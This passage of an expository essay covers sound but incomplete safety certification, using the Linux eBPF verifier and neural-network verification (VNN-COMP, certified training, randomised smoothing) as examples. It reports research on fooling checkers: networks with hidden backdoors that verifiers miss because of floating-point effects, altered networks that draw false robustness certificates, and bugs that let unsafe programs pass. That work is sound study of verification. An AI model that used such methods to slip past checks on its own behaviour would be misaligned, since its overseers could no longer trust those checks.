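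They describe a loop with two parts. A proposer suggests candidates, such as inputs that might break a program, and a checker tests each one. The loop answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the test, and "no" if none has passed after a set number of tries. A "yes" is always right, because anyone can check the candidate. But if the underlying question is undecidable, the loop wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases. This follows from the same argument that showed why a sound certifier misses infinitely many safe programs. If the loop made only finitely many mistakes, someone could add a table of corrections, and the result would decide an undecidable question, which is impossible.

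The argument's only assumption about the proposer is that it is a computable procedure that always produces a next candidate. It therefore applies equally to a list of all possible inputs and to the best model that anyone will ever train. A better proposer finds more faults in the time available, but a search that finds none proves there are none only if somebody knows how far the search has to go and it has gone that far. On a finite machine such a limit exists, but it is far too large to reach in practice.

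The loop is wrong about infinitely many programs, but we can't infer from this how often it is wrong about the programs people submit. An assessor might learn from experience that a certain search rarely misses anything, which would be evidence about that search and those programs. This evidence would not make the assessor sound, and it would weaken if developers or AI systems started writing programs with the search in mind.

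The search for a safety proof has the same limits, since it too can end without finding a proof that exists. Under default-deny, though, this only means rejecting a safe program, whose developer can then submit a better proof or a simpler program.

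## The Linux kernel's check on eBPF programs

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a working gatekeeper of the kind that Pérez-Acle describes. eBPF (from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter") lets people add small programs to a running kernel, such as programs that filter network traffic or record what a machine is doing. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier checks each program when someone tries to load it, and the kernel refuses any that fail. The verifier runs on billions of devices, according to *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024).

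The verifier is an example of default-deny in daily use. Its developers intend it to be sound and accept that it is incomplete. Researchers have closely studied both the safe programs it rejects and the faulty ones it has approved.

### What the verifier checks

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules for eBPF programs. A program may use only memory the kernel has made available to it, and must treat the data there as the right type. It must release every lock or other resource it takes. It must also stay within the kernel's small, fixed stack, avoid undefined operations such as dividing by zero, and eventually finish.

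Most of these are safety properties in Lamport's sense, but finishing is a liveness property. The verifier replaces it with a stricter condition that it can check, which is that its analysis must reach the end of every path through the program within a limit of one million processed instructions. It therefore rejects programs that would finish but take too long to analyse, along with those that never finish.

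According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier simulates each instruction on each path through the program, without running the program on real inputs. It records information about the value in each register, a processor slot that holds a value. If a program copies a pointer (a memory address) into another register, the verifier records a pointer there too. If the program adds two pointers, the verifier records the sum as a plain number, because it is not a valid address, and rejects any later use of it as an address.

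The verifier records a range of possible values for each number. Running a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves is called abstract interpretation. The verifier keeps four ranges for each register because the same bits can stand for a signed or an unsigned number, and the program can use all 64 bits or only 32. It also records whether each bit is known to be 0, known to be 1 or unknown. If the last two bits are known to be 0, the number is a multiple of four, which a range alone can't express.

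Adding a number in [a, b] to one in [c, d] gives a number in [a + c, b + d]. If the sum could exceed the largest 64-bit number and wrap round to a small one, the verifier records that the result could be anything. In general, suppose f is the real operation and g is the verifier's version of it for ranges. Then g is sound if, for all ranges A and B,

f(x, y) lies in g(A, B) for every x in A and every y in B.

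An unnecessarily wide range can only make the verifier reject safe programs. Omitting a value the program can produce is much worse, because the verifier may then approve an out-of-bounds memory access.

### A write that always ends at byte 800

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two stack traces, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. (A stack trace lists the functions a program is in the middle of running.) The first call writes at most 800 bytes from the start of the buffer and returns either the number of bytes written, *usize*, or a negative error code. If the result is negative, the program stops. Otherwise, the second call starts at byte *usize* and writes at most 800 − *usize* bytes, which is the space left.

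If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and has room for 500. Whatever the value of *usize*, the second write can't go past byte

*usize* + (800 − *usize*) = 800.

The verifier handles the second write's starting offset and maximum length separately. Because *usize* is in [0, 800], the offset is too. The maximum length is 800 minus a number in [0, 800], so it is also in [0, 800]. To find where the write could end, the verifier adds the two ranges and gets [0, 1600]. That range is not inside [0, 800], so the verifier rejects the program.

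A write could reach byte 1,600 only if the offset and length were both 800, but when the offset is 800, the length is 0. Each range is correct and as narrow as it can be, but the ranges don't capture the fact that offset and length always add up to 800. Monniaux's program that subtracted a number from its own copy failed for the same reason.

In real programs, the verifier can lose track of relations between values in less obvious ways. One program from the monitoring project Inspektor Gadget copies a number, checks that the copy is at most 499, and then uses the original as a position in a 501-byte table. The access is safe, but the verifier narrows only the copy's range after the check. It rejects the program because its range for the original still extends to 511.

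Some forms of abstract interpretation do record relations, such as upper limits on the sum of two variables. Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel because they are slow and would add a lot of code to a component that everybody has to trust. These methods would certify the program easily, but the kernel leaves them out for speed and simplicity. The rejection therefore has little to do with the theorem that every sound certifier misses some safe programs.

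### What false rejections cost developers

Jia and colleagues searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes developers made to get past the verifier. They found 72 changes to programs that were already safe. They also discussed two problems from other projects, which seems to be why their categories add up to 74.

| What developers did | Cases | Example |
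|---|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 | BMC, a cache for a database server, needed two programs and ended up with seven |
| Steered the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 | Cilium's developers wrote one memory access in assembly language |
| Rearranged code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 | Cilium's developers moved a shared check into a function of its own |
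| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 | Cilium's developers avoided a valid access that some kernel versions reject |
| Rewrote standard functions | 1 | Aya's developers wrote their own routines for filling and copying memory |

The programs in the largest category were too big or had too many branches for the verifier to finish, a problem unrelated to lost relations. To get past the verifier, BMC's developers also had to limit the size of the data BMC handles, so the program lost some of its intended function. Loops often keep the verifier from finishing. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a 2026 article from the news site LWN, explains that the verifier goes through a simple loop one iteration at a time and can hit its instruction limit where a better method would not.

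Because Jia and colleagues searched for false rejections, their study can't show how common these are. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, started from rejections of all kinds. They collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 of the rejections on one recent kernel. In 191 cases, they attributed the rejection to a bug in the program. In the other 44, or 19 per cent, the source code was correct, and they traced 18 of these rejections to the compiler, 14 to the system's setup and 12 to the verifier itself.

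These figures suggest that most rejections are correct, but they probably understate the number of false rejections. Zheng and colleagues counted a rejection as a program bug if the repair changed the program's source code. Many of the repairs in Jia and colleagues' study also changed the source code, even though the programs were all already safe. Neither study measures coverage, which would require knowing how many safe programs the verifier accepts.

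A developer often can't tell a deserved rejection from a false one. Of the 235 rejections, 47 per cent returned the same general error code, and the most frequent error message had nine causes. Error messages show the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake, or the point where the verifier lost information, is usually earlier. A message such as "invalid access" also sounds like proof that the program is unsafe, though the verifier has no counterexample and has only failed to certify the program.

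Better explanations of why the verifier rejected a program help language models repair it. Zheng and colleagues wrote bpfix, a tool that uses the verifier's log to find where a rejected program lost the information needed to pass. Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized model, repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt with the raw log and 38 with bpfix's explanation. A repair counted only if the program passed both the verifier and tests of its intended function.

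### Letting the developer bring the proof

The kernel can accept more programs without doing more searching itself if the developer supplies a proof that the program is safe. Necula and Lee proposed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in 1996. In their scheme, the kernel publishes its safety rules so that the developer knows what to prove. The kernel doesn't have to trust the developer, because a false proof should fail the check.

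The difficulty is producing proofs of a manageable size. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) presented a version for eBPF, but according to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier cannot show that a program is safe. Sun (2025) describes it in a set of proposed kernel changes, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When a check fails, the verifier goes back over the instructions that led to it and records exact formulas in place of ranges. It uses these to build a condition that is true when the program takes this path and the check fails. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the condition can never be true. If it succeeds, it sends the proof to the kernel, which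 checks it and resumes verification where it stopped.

For the 800-byte buffer, the condition is that s is between 0 and 800 and that

s + (800 − s) > 800,

where s stands for *usize*. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal only with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest show that the left side equals 800, so that the condition would require 800 to be greater than 800, which is a contradiction. The program is therefore safe for every value of *usize*.

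The kernel has to trust a proof checker of about 5,000 lines of code, but not the solver, which has more than 500,000. The checker goes through the proof once, from start to finish. The kernel also writes the condition itself and checks that the proof is about that condition, so a developer can't get a program approved with a valid proof of some other statement, as could happen with the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture.

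With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected (79 per cent). Alexei Starovoitov, a kernel developer, remarked that many of the failures were similar. Sun explained that the project's collection held 1,588 files, many of them the same program compiled with different settings, and that removing duplicates left 512. Cai and colleagues later tried all 1,588 files, and the kernel accepted 1,226 (77 per cent). The acceptance rate seems reliable for this collection, but developers may encounter a different mix of rejections.

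A related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler produce the proofs in advance and store them in the program file, so the kernel doesn't have to pause to request them. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects together got the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) goes further and proposes that the developer's tools supply the invariants for the whole program, including its loops. The kernel would check each invariant in the same way as for the buffer shared by a producer and a consumer, and confirm it is strong enough to justify each memory access. Compilers often already have such invariants but have no way to pass them on. Fink's prototype works for only some kinds of eBPF programs so far.

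Jia and colleagues want to do without the verifier. Their system, Rex, requires developers to write kernel programs in the safe part of the programming language Rust, where the compiler enforces most of the memory and type rules. Rex checks termination and stack use while the program runs, and a timer stops any program that runs too long. Programs are no longer rejected for their size, because nobody has to prove in advance that they will finish. However, the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler and its tools.

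### When the verifier breaks its own rules

All of this assumes that the verifier is sound, and it often has not been. Shachnai and colleagues describe Agni, a tool that checks the verifier's arithmetic. Agni translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to determine whether an operation can produce a range that omits a possible result. This tests the soundness condition for g given above on the code the kernel runs. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19.

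Kernel developers had since fixed all 27 faults in changes made for other reasons. That is reassuring about the later versions, but people had been relying on earlier versions with faults that nobody had noticed, even though the developers tested the verifier extensively.

Agni also found six operations that were unsound by themselves, but no actual program could exploit them because a later step shared by all operations corrected the ranges. Shachnai and colleagues fixed them anyway, partly because a change to the shared step could have exposed the errors and partly to make Agni faster. As the shared step grew more complicated, Agni's running time had risen from hours to weeks, and for the newest kernels it didn't finish at all. Once each operation was sound by itself, Agni could check the operations and the shared step separately, and it finished again. The kernel's developers now run Agni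 in their routine tests of the verifier.

Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, instead compared the verifier's verdicts with a solver's. They wrote a formal specification of what eBPF instructions do and which safety rules programs must follow, then generated test programs and used the solver to determine whether each one was safe. The disagreements led them to 13 bugs. Some, including serious ones that could let an attacker gain privileges, made the verifier accept unsafe programs, while others made it reject safe programs.

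Proof-carrying code adds a proof checker, which can itself be wrong. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while trying to prove it correct, separate from the 13 mentioned earlier. Six were faulty rules of inference. One of these rules compares two products and is true of ordinary whole numbers, but it can fail on computers, which store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so products can wrap round. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. The other bugs were four missing checks, two memory errors and one kind of proof step that the checker didn't check at all.

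For that last kind of step, the checker simply accepted whatever conclusion the proof supplied. Such steps made up 7.2 per cent of the steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation, and the proof for the 800-byte buffer contains one. The conclusions in those proofs were true, so every test with correct proofs succeeded. BCF was still a proposal when Sun posted it, and Cai and colleagues tested it in a modified kernel. They confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker would also accept false proofs, and therefore unsafe programs. The change was meant to raise coverage, but it made the kernel's check unsound.

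The replacement checker, Keel, has a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the condition really is impossible. Further proofs show that its C code does what the Lean version does, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory that grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Keel reached the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files, rejected the false proofs, and ran 1.3 times as fast in the kernel. Making the checker sound did not reduce coverage here, because the useful proofs had never depended on the bugs.

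Keel still relies on several things that nobody has proved correct. The most important is the verifier, which generates the condition to be proved. If that condition is wrong, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Keel also relies on Cai and colleagues' definition of computer arithmetic, their description of how the kernel's own functions behave, the C compiler, and Lean, which has had soundness bugs.

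Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much of the work of writing the checker and its proofs. The part of the proofs that links the C code to the Lean version runs to more than 52,000 lines. Nobody had to trust the AI systems, because Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. Unless Lean has a bug, a mistake by an AI system could make a proof fail but could not get a false theorem accepted, though people still had to choose which theorems to prove.

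### Harm that the rules do not cover

Even a sound verifier would approve some harmful programs. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted, eight of which developers have fixed in the original projects. Heimdall uses a language model to translate a program from C into Rust, then tries to prove that the two versions always behave the same way. If they can behave differently, either the translation is wrong or the original has a bug that the Rust version doesn't reproduce. Heimdall proved the translation equivalent for 109 of 115 programs.

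Some of the bugs were ordinary slips. Part of BMC returned 2 to let a network packet through. That code is correct for programs that handle incoming packets at one point in the kernel, but where this part ran, 2 means "drop the packet". The verifier accepts any number there. Two monitoring tools cut off command names because they passed the size of an address instead of the size of the text. Katran, which Meta uses to spread traffic across its servers, had a single equals sign where it needed two, so it changed a value instead of comparing it.

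Other bugs did more damage because they exposed kernel memory to ordinary programs. In two cases, this revealed the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder. Even so, these programs stayed within the memory the verifier allowed them to use.

These failures have a different cause from the ones Agni found, though in both cases an approved program can do harm. Agni found bugs in the verifier's arithmetic that could let in programs that break the kernel's rules, and correcting the verifier would keep those programs out. Heimdall's nine programs obeyed the rules as specified, so proving the verifier correct would not have kept out any of them.

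Adding rules to the verifier would help only partly, because it checks the compiled program. Compilation turns a named field into a range of bytes and the code for "pass" into the number 2. Dasu and colleagues therefore want a separate check on the source code, with the verifier still checking the compiled program. Their own check covers obligations that hold for every program of a given type, such as giving a value to every byte that the program publishes. It can't determine whether a program does what its author intended, because it has no description of that intent.

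Sometimes it isn't clear which kind of failure has occurred. Dasu and colleagues note that people often describe the verifier's safety properties only informally, on mailing lists and in code comments. If nobody has written a rule down exactly, developers can disagree about whether a program broke it.

### Who may load programs, and under which rules

On Linux, permission to submit a program is separate from the verifier's check and depends on privileges that an administrator grants. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *KrakenGuard* that these privileges are broad. Anyone with the main eBPF privilege can load programs at many points in the kernel, and the administrator can't easily allow one use without allowing the others. The kernel can also check a digital signature on a program, as the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* page explains. A signature shows that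 the holder of a certain key approved this exact code, but the kernel relies on that person's judgment that the code deserved approval.

How much an unsound verifier matters depends on who can load programs, and the sources disagree about this. Jia and colleagues say that the verifier exists to catch honest mistakes by people who already have full control of the machine, and that eBPF's developers no longer try to support untrusted users. On this view, a rare gap in the verifier is tolerable, because an honest developer is unlikely to hit it by accident. Fink calls the verifier a security boundary that has to deal with untrusted programs, which would make even one gap a serious problem, since an attacker will look for it. The first view seems closer to how Linux is run today, but it makes safety depend largely on whoever grants the privileges.

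People also choose the verifier's rules, and they set different rules for different users. In a stricter mode for unprivileged users, the verifier rejects all arithmetic on pointers so that programs can't reveal kernel addresses. For some privileged users, Linux waives the rule against reading stack memory that the program hasn't yet written to, and relies on the developer to be careful. The certified class therefore differs between users, and the kernel may refuse a program from one user but run it for another.

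Proof-carrying code makes these choices harder to leave vague, because the developer's tools and the kernel must use the same exact statement of what has to be proved. Fink describes writing that statement as a central problem. It has to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and somebody has to revise it whenever the kernel changes.

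## Proofs about neural networks

Unlike an eBPF program, whose instructions somebody wrote for a purpose, a neural network consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, that a training process adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Reading these numbers reveals very little about how the network will behave. But a simple network is easier to certify than a program in one respect. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic on every input and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

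### A region of inputs and a condition on the output

A specification for a network usually has two parts, a region D of inputs and a condition P on the output. If f is the function that the network computes, the claim to prove is:

for every x in D, f(x) satisfies P.

This is another "for all cases" claim, so one counterexample in D refutes it.

The best-known examples are the ACAS Xu networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's state and scores five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property might require that "no turn needed" never gets the lowest score when another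 aircraft is close and straight ahead. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 claims to prove or refute.

For image classifiers, the usual region is a small neighbourhood of one image. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A perturbation limit of 8/255 lets each number move up or down by as much as 8. The condition is that the network gives every image in the neighbourhood the same class as the original. Researchers study this property, called local robustness, because changes too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. The neighbourhood of one photograph can contain 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits, so nobody can test them all.

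The ACAS Xu properties specify what an aircraft should do. Local robustness requires only that the network's answer stay the same when the input changes slightly, so a network can be robust on an image it misclassifies.

### Exact answers exist but can take too long

Most of these networks use a function named ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU to it, so the neuron is either on and outputs the sum, or off and outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. A standard method, linear programming, can then check whether any input with that on-off pattern breaks the condition.

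A ReLU network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. If linear inequalities describe the region and the condition, exact verification is decidable because a program can check every pattern. But 300 neurons allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, as many as the states of a computer with 300 bits of memory.

Clever methods avoid most of the patterns on most networks, but probably not on all. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). A method that was always fast could therefore also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard.

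One of those problems is 3-SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. A small network can represent this, with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when all the clauses are true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make the sum 0, even when no choice of true and false works. To rule them out, the network uses two more neurons for each variable to add ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that Edoardo Manino built on this principle.

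### Bounding and splitting

Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The specification requires y to be at least 0.5. Neither sum is negative in this range, so y is always (x + 1) − x = 1, and the network is safe.

Interval arithmetic, which the eBPF verifier also uses, puts the first term in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 2]. The lower bound is below 0.5, so the proof fails. Interval arithmetic again ignores that both terms depend on the same x. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes", although the approach works well in practice.

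One remedy is to split the range at 0.5:

- For x in [0, 0.5], the terms are in [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so y is in [0.5, 1.5].
- For x in [0.5, 1], the terms are in [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], so y is again in [0.5, 1.5].

Both halves meet the requirement, and together they cover every input, so the verifier can certify the network. With k equal pieces, the lower bound on y is 1 − 1/k. Proving that y is at least 0.9 would take ten pieces, and proving that it is at least 0.99 would take a hundred. In this network y is always at least 1, but no number of pieces is enough to prove that.

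Linear bounds do better because they keep each term as a formula in x. Here the terms are x + 1 and x, so their difference is exactly 1. The method is less exact when a neuron can be either on or off. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and y must be at least 0. The first term is still x + 1. The second is 0 for negative x and x for positive x, so it never rises above (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative on this range. Plain intervals would give a lower bound of −1.

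Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region, using a method that takes little compute. If these don't prove the claim, it splits the problem, computes bounds for each part, and splits any part it still can't prove. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the range of an input, as above, or consider a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately. Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five. Halving the range of each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers of large image classifiers usually split on neurons.

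The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which runs on graphics processors and came first in both 2025 and 2026. The α part adjusts the linear bounds to make them as tight as it can, and the β part tightens them further using what each split has established about a neuron. Several such tools are complete for ReLU networks in principle. PyRAT's developers, for example, promise a true or false answer "given enough time" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). With a time limit, the verifier leaves some claims undecided.

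### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 verifiers competed to prove or refute 3,618 claims about neural networks. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored 0. Answering therefore raised a verifier's expected score only if the answer had more than about a 94 per cent chance of being right, almost the same threshold as for proofs in SV-COMP. α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 claims in the main track.

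| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| Agate (last of 13) | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

The top three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu claims, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, so each tool certified every safe case in this set. When researchers first tried these claims, some took days and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

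The column of wrong answers doesn't show how many were false proofs. It also counts invalid counterexamples, which lose points but don't approve anything unsafe. Agate's developer, for instance, blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

The competition can also miss false proofs, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that has a valid counterexample, so a false proof receives no penalty if no tool finds a counterexample. A tool named ACT reported that all 200 claims in a benchmark on small vision transformers were true, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which a standard attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT may have deserved its full score there, but it lost points for ten answers on other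 benchmarks.

SobolBox shows the weakness more clearly. It samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes for a violation, and may answer "true" if it finds none. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without penalty, and each earned as many points as a proof.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better test of soundness. Examples include Manino's 3-SAT networks and SoundnessBench, in which α,β-CROWN's own team planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Of the 60 claims in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN got 59 right, and the judges marked its other answer wrong. Vibecheck got 53 right and left seven undecided, but won the benchmark by 530 points to 440. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

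Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as developers do with proof-carrying code. For now, anyone who accepts a verifier's certificate has to trust the verifier's code.

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some covered changes to a single pixel, and others covered changes to all 150,528 pixel values. Size isn't the only difficulty. The benchmark also included three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, most of which could only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about these networks, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

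### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can make proofs easier by changing the network. In certified training, they compute bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalise the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for VNN-COMP and tested each on 10,000 images, giving the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is an image dataset with 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which the verifier also proves local robustness.

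| Images and perturbation limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

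The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without a verdict.

The narrower network at 8/255 classifies 57.19 per cent of the images correctly. The verifier certifies 35.49 per cent of the images and leaves 1.34 per cent undecided. The rest of the correctly classified images, about 20 per cent of the total, must have a counterexample nearby. So the verifier certifies at least 96 per cent of the images that are really safe, and most of the gap between 57.19 and 35.49 per cent comes from the network's lack of robustness.

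The wide network at 2/255, by contrast, is more accurate than the narrow one but has fewer certificates, and 14.33 per cent of its cases are undecided. If all of those are safe, the verifier's coverage is only 81 per cent, and the wide network is the more robust of the two.

Networks trained for proof are also less accurate on ordinary images. With the same narrow design, raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers standard accuracy from 83.54 to 57.19 per cent. Classifiers not trained for proof had passed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 by about 2020. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained to resist attacks, but not to allow proofs, reached about 94 per cent and withstood a standard set of attacks at 8/255 on about 74 per cent of the test images.

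The 74 per cent and 35.49 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. Tested robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed, while certified robustness is a lower bound. The networks also differ in size and training. But anyone who accepts only certified networks currently has to use a much less accurate classifier, and also loses some safe cases that the verifier can't certify.

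### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can provide a weaker certificate for networks too large for these verifiers. The method, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each answer can't differ much between them.

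Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the leading class would win a share p of all possible votes, with p above one half. Then the answer stays the same for every image within the distance

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the formula gives about 0.58.

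The procedure can't count all possible votes, so it takes a sample and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. It abstains if that estimate isn't above one half. The sample may be unrepresentative, so a certificate has a small chance of being false, often set at 0.1 per cent. The method avoids Agarwal's argument about finite testing by accepting this chance and by certifying the vote instead of the network. However, each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network.

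### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store 2⁵³ + 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order of a network's additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many images the network processes at once, and may even vary at random.

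Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. They then built networks that exploit this difference by adding neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. The added neurons compute sums like the one above and, depending on the result, switch on a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another scored 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed one at a time on the same graphics processor.

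Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, including earlier members of the CROWN family. All of them missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of additions. A verifier could copy the deployed network's order exactly if that order is fixed and known. Otherwise it has to allow for every possible order, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

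Somebody sabotaged these networks on purpose, so they don't show how much the gap matters for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at both. The certificates in that work rest on a number L that limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can change as the input changes. If the lead is m and the input can move by at most ε, the answer is safe when

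m > L × ε.

Murray started with a certifier that calculates exactly and has a machine-checked proof of soundness for real-number networks. The certifier still issued false certificates for networks that nobody had tampered with, but only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. At the usual perturbation limits, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then altered the networks by adding large numbers that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Murray did the same for 370 approved CIFAR-10 images. The certifier can't distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one because the two are nearly the same in exact arithmetic.

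Murray's repair requires a bigger lead, with an allowance for the largest possible rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of images that get a certificate drops only from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent for digits, but from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding in a more precise run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95 per cent. The allowance does not reduce the share certified in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic no images are certified. Keel made the kernel's proof checker sound without losing any useful proofs, whereas making certification sound for the deployed network means certifying fewer images. The repair also leaves a gap, because the proofs cover the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

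Murray writes that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA are among the tools that assume real arithmetic, so their certificates apply to an idealised network. The competition's organisers faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In 2026 they gave full points to a counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, but they didn't let it overturn another tool's proof.

Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, which is fast enough to use while a system is running. A certificate for a test image is of little use for new photographs, but a system could apply default-deny to single decisions by checking each new photograph and refusing to act without a certificate. With the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, even the better version would refuse to act on about two images in three.

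### What anyone has proved about language models

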